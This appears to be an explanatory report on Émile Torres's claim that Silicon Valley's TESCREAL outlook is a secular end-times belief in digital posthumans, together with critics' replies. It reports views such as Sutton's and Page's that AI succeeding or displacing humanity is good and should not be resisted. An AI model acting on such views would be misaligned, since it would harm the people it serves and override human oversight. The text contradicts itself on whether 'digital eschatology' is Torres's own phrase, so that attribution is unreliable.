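# "Digital eschatology": Émile Torres on digital posthumans as a secular end-times belief, and the replies

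## What Torres wrote, and whether "digital eschatology" is their phrase

"Digital eschatology" is a label for an argument by the American philosopher Émile P. Torres about the beliefs of the people who build and fund artificial intelligence. An eschatology is a doctrine about how the present world ends and what follows it. In Christian versions, Jesus returns, judges the living and the dead, and a new world begins. Torres holds that much of Silicon Valley has a version without God, in which biological humanity gives way to beings that live on computers and fill the universe. The label does not seem to be Torres's own. Torres often writes about eschatology and about digital successors to humanity, but uses other words to connect the two.

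Torres calls the outlook as a whole TESCREAL, an acronym they introduced with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2023. It stands for seven movements or schools of thought, and most of the argument depends on what the seven have in common.

### The seven parts of TESCREAL

Torres explained each letter of the acronym in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which the online magazine Truthdig published in June 2023. The essay is a polemic (Torres calls transhumanism "eugenics on steroids"), so the definitions in this report are plainer than Torres's.

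- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, mind and lifespan.
- Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement, which took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s around ideals such as perpetual progress and self-transformation.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that technological change will at some point outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should help to bring that moment about.
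- Cosmism, in the modern form for which the computer scientist Ben Goertzel wrote a manifesto, looks forward to humans merging with technology and in time re-engineering space and time themselves.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a web forum for better reasoning that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and not the philosophy of Descartes and Leibniz.
- Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.
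- Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, holds that making the distant future go better should be one of people's main moral concerns today.

The letters in TESCREAL follow the rough order in which the movements appeared. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the set and treats the next three as variants of it. Extropianism has mostly merged into its successors, but Torres keeps its letter because of what they took from it.

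Torres is less clear about who counts as a "TESCREAList". Early in the essay, they apply the word to someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later they define it as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies, which includes far more people, many of whom would reject half the list. By November 2026 the emphasis had moved again. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), a newsletter post for journalists, Torres recommends reading the acronym as a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley that also records its origins. The objection that a given effective altruist has no interest in space colonies is a good one against the 2023 definitions, but it is weaker against the 2026 version, which describes a milieu rather than individual people.

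### Mind uploading and digital posthumans

Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it runs there. Nobody has done it. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain with its microscopic structure intact, then record that structure in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. A few people have already made arrangements. In 2018 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed up with Nectome, a start-up that offers to preserve brains for later uploading. Torres notes in the 2023 essay that Nectome's procedure requires killing the customer.

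An upload would be one kind of digital posthuman, a being that runs on computers and succeeds or surpasses humans. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, an article for The Nation, Torres (2026) describes such beings as pure software that has no body, does not age, and can exchange memories and personality traits until separate individuals merge into a hive mind. Torres concludes that they would differ from us so much that we would class them as a new species. Some of this goes well beyond uploading, since a copied mind could run on its own machine, share nothing, and remain as separate from others as people are now.

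The other kind of digital posthuman was never human. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), written for the website Tech Policy Press, Torres distinguishes between people who would digitize themselves and people who would build autonomous AIs, entirely separate from us, to replace us. Torres adds that the two plans are compatible. In The Nation, Torres uses "digital posthumans" only for uploads, but elsewhere uses the term more broadly, as in the newsletter's phrase about posthumans that "we create or become". The broader sense is the one that matters for the argument about eschatology.

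Some transhumanists want to remain biological. The investor Peter Thiel told The New York Times in 2025 that he would rather keep his body than have a program simulate him, so Torres classes him as a biological transhumanist. Torres calls the wish to do away with biology altogether "digital eugenics."

### From adherent to critic

Torres grew up in an evangelical Christian faith and left it, and transhumanism then filled what they have called "a religion-shaped hole", according to *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, a Religion News Service profile from May 2026. Torres told R. U. Sirius, in an interview for the magazine Mindplex, that they first met transhumanism in the mid-2000s, disliked it, and wrote their second published paper as a critique of it. They became "a sort of transhumanist" only later.

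In the newsletter, Torres says they were an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. They spent much of that time writing about existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for threats that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin its potential. A 2023 survey ranked Torres sixth among contributors to that literature by number of publications. So they know the field's texts and many of its people at first hand, which few outside critics do. Their memory of their own beliefs is good evidence that someone in the movement could hold the view they describe, but much weaker evidence of what any particular executive believes. For that, Torres has to rely on interviews, blog posts and tweets, as everyone else does.

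The break became widely known in 2021 through an essay in the magazine Aeon, "Against longtermism". Torres, who had earlier published a book defending the general idea, now called longtermism quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. The comparison with religion therefore came before the acronym, and at that stage it applied only to longtermism.

Torres broadened their criticism in 2023, when they curated a series for Truthdig titled *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*. The opening essay, published on January 23, discussed a racist email that Bostrom sent as a graduate student in 1996 and that Torres came across in 2022. It traced a line from scientific racism to longtermism. The June essay on the acronym was part of the same series. Torres now describes themself as an "ardent apostate".

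### The paper with Gebru

Accounts of TESCREAL differ over its date because the word reached the public before the paper that defines it. In June 2023 Torres wrote that they had coined the acronym in an "as-yet unpublished" paper with Gebru. By then Gebru was using it regularly on social media, and several newspapers and websites had picked it up. The journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024 as "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". Globaia, which has made a public guide to it, gives the reference as volume 29, number 4. Religion News Service refers to the pair's "2023 paper", which is the right year for the draft but not for the publication. Torres says that they proposed the acronym, while Data & Society, a research organization with which Torres is affiliated, credits both. These accounts are compatible, since the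 word first appeared in joint work.

The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas, and why so many organizations want to build one. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the project are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. In the abstract, reproduced in *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they say that racism, classism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists persist in the AGI movement. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and of "benefiting humanity" serves to evade accountability. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test a system for safety if nobody has defined what it is for. They want researchers to build tools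 for specific tasks.

Transhumanism is linked to eugenics partly through people such as Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Both movements also set out to produce a better kind of human. "Utopia" in the paper's title refers to what AGI is supposed to deliver: abundance and immortality, then a civilization spread among the stars.

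Torres and Gebru also attribute an eschatology to the TESCREAL bundle in their joint work. Jaiswal's summary of that work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), lists eschatology, in a utopian form and an apocalyptic one, among the features that the seven ideologies share. Torres also makes the harsher claim that leading figures in AI want or would accept the disappearance of the human species, a position Torres calls pro-extinctionism. This claim appears in the Tech Policy Press article and in *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally* (2025), an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, neither of which Gebru co-wrote.

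The claim about eugenics could also be true without the claim about eschatology, and vice versa. Someone could think the eugenic ancestry is exaggerated, or irrelevant to what people in AI believe today, and still find that those people expect the world of biological humans to end.

### The phrase

The June 2023 essay does not use the word "eschatology". It describes a "new, secular religion" with its own heaven, its own resurrection for those who freeze their bodies, and a God whom engineers will build. *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, which Truthdig published in April 2025, does use the term. Torres first gives its Greek meaning, "the study of last things", and then makes the central claim that a "descriptive eschatology" has taken hold in Silicon Valley, meaning a conviction that digital beings will take over from biological ones within decades and that nobody can prevent it. The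 words "digital" and "eschatology" appear in the same sentence of that essay, a few words apart.

The same essay contains the expression "atheistic eschatology", which Torres credits to Douglas Rushkoff. Rushkoff, a media theorist, describes a similar outlook among technology billionaires in *Survival of the Richest* (2022), where he calls it "The Mindset".

Later texts contain more variants. The Religion News Service profile reports Torres's view that TESCREAL has room for a "clash of eschatologies" between "doomers", who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who expect it to bring paradise and want it soon. The Nation article uses the phrase "digital afterlife", but it refers to the fate of a rich individual, whereas an eschatology is about the fate of the world. The fullest version is in the November 2026 newsletter, where Torres puts "a posthuman, space-expansionist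 eschatology" at the heart of the TESCREAL worldview. In this eschatology, people develop superintelligence, remake humanity, create or become one or more new species, and colonize the universe, until trillions of digital posthumans live in virtual worlds on planet-sized computers.

None of these is "digital eschatology", and there is no known use of those exact words by Torres. They have published four books, the latest of them *Human Extinction* (2024), and a great deal of journalism, so they may have used the phrase somewhere. An entry on TESCREAL for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia and another book are forthcoming and may introduce new terms. For now, the phrase is best treated as a label for Torres's thesis and kept out of quotation marks when the thesis is attributed to them. The label is mostly fair, but it leaves out the conquest of space, which Torres's own formula includes, and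 it fits badly with transhumanists like Thiel who hope to become posthuman in their biological bodies.

Other scholars have used similar terms. The political theorist Elke Schwarz wrote of "techno-eschatology" in January 2025, a few months before Torres's Truthdig essay. That term seems broader, since it does not require that humanity's successors be digital, or that there be successors at all. DeLashmutt's *A Better Life Through Information Technology?* examines the "techno-theological eschatology" of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, and finds that all three treat information technology as a matter of ultimate significance. Paura's *A Rapture of the Nerds?* is closest to Torres in substance. It compares "transhumanist eschatology" with the Christian doctrine of the Second Coming, and describes a program that seeks immortality through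 computer emulations of human brains and offers its followers an explicit vision of the ultimate future of civilization.

Torres is thus not alone in reading digital immortality as religious, and this reading does not require hostility to the people it describes. DeLashmutt and Paura mainly compare doctrines, but Torres also makes a claim about causes. Torres argues in the newsletter that the race to superintelligence began for "ideological-eschatological" reasons and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT's release in 2022. This is a historical claim about why certain companies exist, so it needs a different kind of evidence than a resemblance between two visions of the end times.

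## Torres's argument that the digital future is a secular end-times belief

"Digital eschatology" is Torres's own phrase. In the July 2026 Nation article, Torres uses it for the belief that digital beings will dominate the future and that they should. This belief combines a prediction with a value judgment, and Torres has much better evidence that powerful people in AI make the prediction than that they share the value judgment.

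Torres makes the argument piecemeal, in essays and interviews from 2023 to 2026. Put in order and at its strongest, it goes like this:

1. Many people in Silicon Valley believe that digital beings will soon replace the biological world, and that nobody can stop this.
2. Many of them also believe that the replacement would be good and that people should help to bring it about.
3. Their hopes closely match Christian promises about the last days, including immortality, resurrection and a paradise without suffering.
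4. They act on these beliefs. In particular, they founded the leading AI companies in order to realize the digital future.
5. The ideology is therefore a threat to humanity in its own right, even if the technology works as its makers intend.

### The prediction

Torres's Truthdig essay on eschatology relies on the distinction between descriptive claims, which concern what is or will be the case, and normative claims, which concern what ought to be. The distinction matters because people often predict things they dread. Torres thinks almost everyone in Silicon Valley accepts the descriptive claim that the future will be digital, because they assume technological progress is unstoppable.

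Torres's main source for that assumption is the "Technological Completion Conjecture", which Bostrom (2009) presented in *The Future of Humanity* as a bolder version of a more cautious idea. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions may change the order in which capabilities arrive. But even if everyone neglects the direct route to a capability, general advances in instruments and theory will eventually make that route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Applied to uploading, the conjecture implies that if a computer can in principle run a human mind, and research continues, somebody will eventually be able to upload one.

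This conjecture is much weaker than the belief Torres describes. Bostrom sets no date. He allows that some physically possible capabilities might be too difficult ever to develop, and he says that one can recognize the importance of technology without any strong form of determinism. He also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. A civilization could know how to upload minds and still contain hardly any uploads. The conjecture leads to the end of biological humanity only with a further premise about what people would choose, or what competition would force on them.

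Sam Altman comes closer to the determinism Torres has in mind. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he wrote that the co-evolution of humans and AI "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. Even he ended by calling for worldwide coordination, which would be of little use if nothing could be changed.

Torres told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that the apparent inevitability of the technologies was one of the main considerations that turned them from a critic of transhumanism into a transhumanist. They reasoned that if nobody could hold back the technologies, opposing them was pointless, and it was better to join the project and steer it. People can therefore join without any enthusiasm for the outcome, simply because they believe it will happen, and this is probably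 the best reason to take the prediction seriously as a social force.

Torres often cites Elon Musk's April 2025 post on X that humanity looked more and more like "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and then has nothing more to do. Torres takes the post to be a statement of humanity's purpose, but quotes it without the opening clause, in which Musk recalled mentioning the idea several years before. Arena's *The Silicon Man* reproduces the earlier post, from August 2014, in which Musk wrote "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. In 2014 Musk was predicting something he did not want. The 2025 post expresses neither regret nor approval, although a post from October 2026 sounds much more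 approving.

Torres also cites Musk's forecast that biological intelligence will make up less than 1 percent of all intelligence. Musk made the forecast in 2024 while answering audience questions at a Milken Institute conference. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, he did not seem to have a timescale in mind, and he added that biological intelligence could serve as a "backstop". The human share could fall below 1 percent without anyone dying if digital intelligence grew fast enough.

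Altman is a more complicated case because he predicts digital successors, hopes to avoid simple replacement, and endorses a merger that he leaves mostly undefined. In his post *The Merge*, he guessed that humans would either act as the bootloader for digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or work out what a successful merge looks like. He preferred the merge because he thought two species that both want to be dominant would come into conflict. The forms he mentioned ranged from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. He did not mention uploading there, but in a 2016 interview with The New Yorker, as Torres quotes it, he called uploading "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people and "not entities to replace them", which Torres treats as public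 relations.

Torres goes too far at the end of the Nation article by writing that, by Altman's own account, the people left out of the merge will be enslaved and then eliminated, and that this is his best-case scenario. The best case in Altman's post is a single team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Altman might not be able to deliver this, and Torres has reasons to expect that only the rich would be let in, but the enslavement is part of the conflict that Altman wanted the merge to prevent.

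Altman's dealings with the brain-preservation company Nectome also amount to less than Torres suggests. *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"* (MIT Technology Review, March 2018) reported that 25 people, including Altman, had paid a refundable $10,000 to join Nectome's waiting list. The company planned to embalm terminally ill patients under general anesthesia, but it had nothing to sell yet, and there was no evidence that memories could be found in dead tissue. A month later, Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* that MIT's Media Lab had terminated its subcontract with the company. Nectome's co-founder Robert McIntyre later described the people on the list as about 30 "early supporters" of his research who had been promised nothing, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain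 preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*.

Torres's remark in The Nation that Altman is "already taking steps to become an AI himself" rests on that deposit. Altman's comments to MIT Technology Review are better evidence of his beliefs. He was fairly sure that minds would be digitized in his lifetime, and said, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." In these comments he made a strong prediction and described a personal plan, but he didn't say what should happen to everyone else.

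### The endorsement

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the most powerful person whom Torres quotes as welcoming digital successors. In the quotation, Page calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and expects an almost certainly good outcome if people let digital minds be free. The word "desirable" makes this a normative claim. The wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who summarized in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* a case that Page made at a party, with Musk arguing against him. Torres wrote in the Truthdig essay that Page "contends" this, but more carefully in The Nation that Page has "reportedly argued" it.

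The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, makes both claims himself. Torres quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that, although AI could displace us from existence, we should not resist. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) also wrote that one can see AI as an inevitable stage in the universe's development, and that people should then embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The inference is doubtful, since many inevitable things are not worth embracing. Sutton has given other grounds elsewhere. At an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he warned against holding AI agents to an inferior status and presented their achievements as extensions of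 our civilization's progress.

Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research firm and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, endorses succession only if the successor has more capability and more moral value than all of humanity. He thinks the great moral aim of AGI should be to create such a "Worthy Successor", one so capable and valuable that we would gladly prefer it to control the government and decide the future of life. He wrote on Facebook that "whatever carries the most sentience" should be in charge. In the lines Torres quotes, Faggella does not predict that such a being will arrive. Those lines also imply that it would be bad for an AI with no experiences to replace us.

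The people who endorse succession on the record are an academic and a podcaster, and the evidence about Page is secondhand. Musk's posts up to 2025 only predict succession, and Altman wants humans to merge with machines instead. Torres also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose statements are hypothetical and harder to classify. These examples show that some respected people believe succession ought to happen, but they only weakly support Torres's suggestion that this belief is orthodoxy among those who run the companies.

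### The likeness to Christian doctrine

An eschatology can be secular. Bostrom says in *The Future of Humanity* that the subject traditionally belonged to theology, but that Hegel, Kant and Marx also explored eschatological themes. He wants to treat it as a matter on which people can hold factually correct beliefs. Torres thinks the religious inheritance extends to what believers hope for.

Torres listed the parallels with religion for Religion News Service. Followers may gain immortality and live in a paradise without suffering, and because they expect to settle space, their heaven will be "in the literal heavens". The counterpart of resurrection is freezing the dead. Torres told Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, an interview for the magazine Tribune, that just about everybody they knew in the movement wore a tag asking to be frozen quickly after death. Torres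 never signed up, mainly because it cost too much. Nectome fits the parallel less well, as Torres half acknowledges in the same interview, because it planned to scan the preserved brain for information rather than revive it. The result might be a copy of the dead person rather than the person.

Torres compares the singularity to the Rapture, the moment when, in some evangelical teaching, Jesus takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The two are alike mostly in that both divide humanity. Torres quotes Ray Kurzweil's warning that people who choose not to upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Torres also likens stories of AI apocalypse to the final judgment, but this resemblance is weak, because the AI in those stories kills the good and the wicked alike. The "general repugnance with the body" that Torres attributes to both traditions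 doesn't fit Christianity well either. Although many Christians have distrusted the flesh, the mainstream doctrine is that the body will rise, whereas an upload leaves it behind for good.

Other scholars also interpret transhumanism as religious, but for different reasons. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, a dissertation at York University in Toronto, argues that it is a surviving form of Christian ideology presented as science. Horváth and Lovász, in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, follow the psychologist William James and define religion by experiences that shape a person's identity, such as feelings of transcendence or of access to hidden knowledge. By that definition, transhumanism could be a religion even if none of its doctrines resembled a Christian one.

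A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still come true, so the comparison is not evidence either way. Torres uses it mainly to show how much beliefs about the end times can move people. One precedent in the Truthdig essay is Hitler's promise of a thousand-year Reich, which mirrored the Millennial Kingdom of Christian prophecy. Another is the United States, where about four in ten adults told the Pew Research Center that they are living in the end times. Some scholars speak of an "Armageddon Lobby" that affects policy in the Middle East because it believes the world cannot end without a Jewish state in Palestine. That doctrine gives believers something to do, but belief in an unstoppable future could just as easily make people passive, so Torres also has to show that it led to action in Silicon Valley.

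### Why the AI companies exist

The founding of the AI companies is Torres's main example of such action. In the November 2026 newsletter, Torres puts ideology before profit as a cause and says that every major company racing to build superintelligence came directly out of the TESCREAL movement. Torres has been less sweeping elsewhere. In the Tribune interview, they said that the companies came about "almost entirely because of these utopian ideologies", but made a possible exception for Meta and called capitalism a big part of what drives the people who run Google and Amazon. In the 2023 interview with Sirius, they attributed the race to AGI to both profit and TESCREALism. These statements are compatible if ideology explains why the race started and profit explains much of its present speed.

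The evidence is mostly personal connections and funding. Torres told Sirius that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, attended transhumanist conferences. His co-founder Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit and received $100,000 from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence after finishing his doctoral thesis. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic with money from backers in the same movement. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

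This makes a convincing case that the movement supplied founders, ideas and early funding, but a less convincing one about motive. Religion News Service reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not focused enough on safety. People who feared that somebody else would build a dangerous AGI had a reason to start a company even if they did not want digital successors. Torres can fairly count this fear as part of the worldview, since it came out of the same milieu, but it is different from the hope of paradise. Scientific ambition could also have motivated the same people. Separating these motives would require letters, pitch documents or testimony from the time of founding, because attendance lists don't show why people started the companies.

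### Why Torres calls the ideology a threat

AI companies usually describe the danger as "misalignment", meaning that a superintelligence might pursue goals its makers never intended and kill everyone. Torres replies in the newsletter that success would also be fatal, because if a superintelligence shares the TESCREAL vision and carries it out, our biological species will almost certainly die out. In the Truthdig essay, Torres therefore ranks the ideology with thermonuclear war as an existential threat and calls companies such as OpenAI "Agents of Doom", a phrase borrowed from the risk scholar Luke Kemp.

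One objection to Torres's argument is that these companies promise cures for disease. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, replies that medicine is not the end game for Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and that he stresses it as a marketing strategy. Torres cites a passage in which Amodei looks forward to "biological freedom", meaning people's control over their own weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. This goes well beyond medicine, but Amodei is writing about individuals choosing what to become. It does not follow, without another step, that those who choose to stay as they are will go extinct. Torres supplies one in The Nation, arguing that as AI takes over, ordinary people will become obsolete, and that obsolete people are disposable.

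Torres thinks the ideology would be dangerous even if nobody ever built a digital posthuman, because of what its followers might do or neglect in pursuit of that future. Torres objects most to a calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk. Bostrom estimates that a mature civilization running minds on computers could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. (Some accounts give 10⁵⁴, which is the total number of years in those lives.) He then supposes that this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, and asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point".

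- The 1 percent credence cuts the expected number of future lives to 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰.
- The reduction in risk is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
- Multiplying the two gives 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives.

Bostrom states the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion human lives, or 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives. His inputs yield a figure ten billion times larger, so his multiple is still correct as a lower bound. The slip doesn't affect the moral question, because both numbers far exceed the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, reducing the risk by about one part in 10⁴⁰ would outweigh the lives of everyone alive today.

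Bostrom was arguing for more work on preventing catastrophes, not for hurting anyone, but Torres worries about a person who takes the sum literally. If that person had to choose between saving a billion people from certain death and making the tiny reduction in risk, the sum would favor letting the billion die. It would even favor killing them if the reduction required it, unless the person held that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Harm to living people has an upper limit, and the imagined future is so large that even a minute chance of securing it outweighs that limit. Torres told Sirius that the concept of existential risk had changed what people in the field saw as the worst part of extinction. They still saw the deaths of eight billion people as very bad, but they saw the loss of everything that might have come later as orders of magnitude worse.

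The calculation depends on counting lives that do not yet exist. Torres said in the Tribune interview that when most people speak of caring about future generations, they mean that whoever lives later should live well. Longtermists, on Torres's account, also mean that more people should exist, so they see an empty galaxy as a loss and filling it with simulated people as a duty.

Torres considers neglect the more immediate danger. About 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Torres thinks billionaires get the message from longtermism that something else matters "way, way more". Torres cites an early longtermist text in which Nick Beckstead argued that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country does more for the far future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are better placed to influence it. Torres complains more broadly that with quantities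 as large as those longtermists use, "you can get the numbers to support basically any conclusion".

In the same interview, however, Torres calls the doctrine a "moral excuse" for what billionaires want to do anyway. If they would neglect the poor and build AI without it, then refuting longtermism would change what they say more than what they do, and the ideology would be less of a threat than Torres claims. Torres could reply that people hold the belief for different reasons. Torres told Sirius that the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, really accepts the abstract case for vast numbers of future people, while many tech billionaires care about the vision because they hope to live in it themselves.

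The size of the threat also depends on how likely the companies are to succeed, and Torres's public position on this has changed. In 2023 they told Sirius that the singularity would probably not happen, and saw no obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to superintelligence. By 2026 they were warning journalists that the situation was urgent. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) adds a danger that arises before any handover to machines is complete. Torres argues that almost nobody wants AI to take over, and that the people who expect to hand power to benevolent machines have not thought hard about how everyone else would respond.

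## How longtermists and other critics reply

Most published replies to Torres defend longtermism or attack the acronym TESCREAL, and few address the charge that people in AI hold a belief about the end times. Avital Balwit's *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* (2021) and Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) appeared two years before the acronym existed and answer only the critique of longtermism. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* discusses the comparison with religion only briefly. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, rejects the acronym but has long accepted that transhumanism has religious features. Bostrom, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres criticizes most often, do not seem to have published a direct reply to the end-times charge.

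### Whether the bundle is one creed

Brennan, a rationalist who wrote the essay for the magazine Asterisk, concedes a good deal to Torres. Brennan thinks outsiders struggle to follow Silicon Valley's arguments about AI because the people arguing share assumptions they seldom state. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely because he expects AI to wipe out humanity, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will greatly shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars". Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

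The assumption about the stars is partly a value judgment. If Brennan is right that it underlies the whole debate, it supports the normative half of Torres's thesis better than the quotations from executives do. But the assumption does not require humanity's descendants to be digital or biological people to disappear.

Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Torres addressed this in an FAQ about TESCREAL published at about the same time. In it, they denied ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with "one or more letters" is a TESCREAList, and said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare do not count. This is hard to reconcile with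 their 2023 definition, which included anyone with links to more than one of the seven, and so would cover a LessWrong regular who gives a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets.

Torres also replies that people who disagree as sharply as Yudkowsky and Andreessen still share almost everything else. "Family disputes can be vicious," Torres told Religion News Service. Torres says that effective altruists and accelerationists disagree about timing but both want a civilization spread over many galaxies. An early accelerationist website did declare "no affinity for biological humans", so the description fits some accelerationists.

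The eschatology label may not fit Andreessen. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. If so, Andreessen disagrees with the rest of the family about whether the present world is about to end, a belief every eschatology requires. But Brennan's remark is hard to reconcile with their own essay, which lists a very strange near future among the assumptions Andreessen shares. Brennan also admits to some kinship: "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran."

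Balwit, who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gives the reply that bears most directly on eschatology, although she was defending longtermism. An eschatology has to say something about what comes at the end, but the longtermists she describes leave that to their descendants. She says that most longtermists deliberately have no grand future in mind. They agree much more about what to avoid than about what they want, and in her experience transhumanism is a fringe view among them. Some would be happy with people living in ordinary bodies on a peaceful Earth for the next billion years. Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible.

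Torres answered in *A Harmful Idea*, a LessWrong post that reprints the first half of Balwit's text with objections between the paragraphs. Torres called the long reflection one of the silliest ideas they had come across, which is a weak argument. Their argument about existential risk is better. Torres imagines that humanity gives up dangerous new technology and lives happily in small green communities for the rest of Earth's history. This would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because humanity would never fulfill its potential.

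Balwit says that Bostrom and Ord object only to losing the option of radical change forever. That distinction helps defend them if the villagers could still change their minds. But if every generation could develop the technology and chose not to, until the oceans evaporated, the potential would be lost even though nobody had taken the choice away. Balwit's description is closer to the view of longtermists who wouldn't call this a catastrophe, since calling it one implies having a particular future in mind.

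Some defenders of longtermism thought Torres was right about its older texts. Belfield wrote that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but that they do not apply to newer versions by Ord, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres's against*, a post on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss their ideas, accuses Torres of conflating longtermism with one brand of technological utopianism. It also grants that some early and well-known longtermists arguably overemphasized that utopianism. So the two sides mostly disagree about how far the movement has since moved away from it. Torres names Ord, Greaves and MacAskill as targets along with Bostrom, and evidently thinks longtermism has not changed much.

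Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the left. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they share some of Torres's criticisms of the ideologies and of Silicon Valley's elites, but they call the framework a conspiracy theory and say it ignores the progressive wing of each philosophy. They criticized the acronym again in November 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*. "Conspiracy" seems the wrong word, because Torres relies mostly on public connections, and most of the seven labels fit Yudkowsky or Bostrom even without secret coordination.

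Hughes and Sennesh are right that the left has been neglected. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, names two British Communists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, as a main inspiration for transhumanism. But Bernal also supported eugenics, and he looked forward to a mechanical man who would mark a "break in organic evolution", so including the left changes the politics of the bundle more than its eschatology.

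Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, belongs to neither camp. He told Religion News Service that the acronym is "highly polemical" and leaves out parts of AI's history that don't fit its narrative. He also blamed the lack of serious scholarly engagement on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the term is new and increasingly common, that whether it is polemical is a matter of opinion, and that people have good reason to be upset about such a dangerous movement. The reply doesn't address the missing history, which is the more damaging criticism because it bears on Torres's claim about what started the race to superintelligence.

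### Whether likeness to religion counts against a belief

Torres has written that twentieth-century atheists invented the TESCREAL heaven because their lives lacked the meaning and hope that religion used to provide. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and finds this natural and "not especially sinister". The example is not entirely secular, since Brennan notes that a religious humanist wrote the manifesto, though many of its signers were atheists. It also answers only part of the comparison with religion, because someone who tries to improve this world by campaigning for better hospitals, for example, does not usually expect to live forever or to see the dead return.

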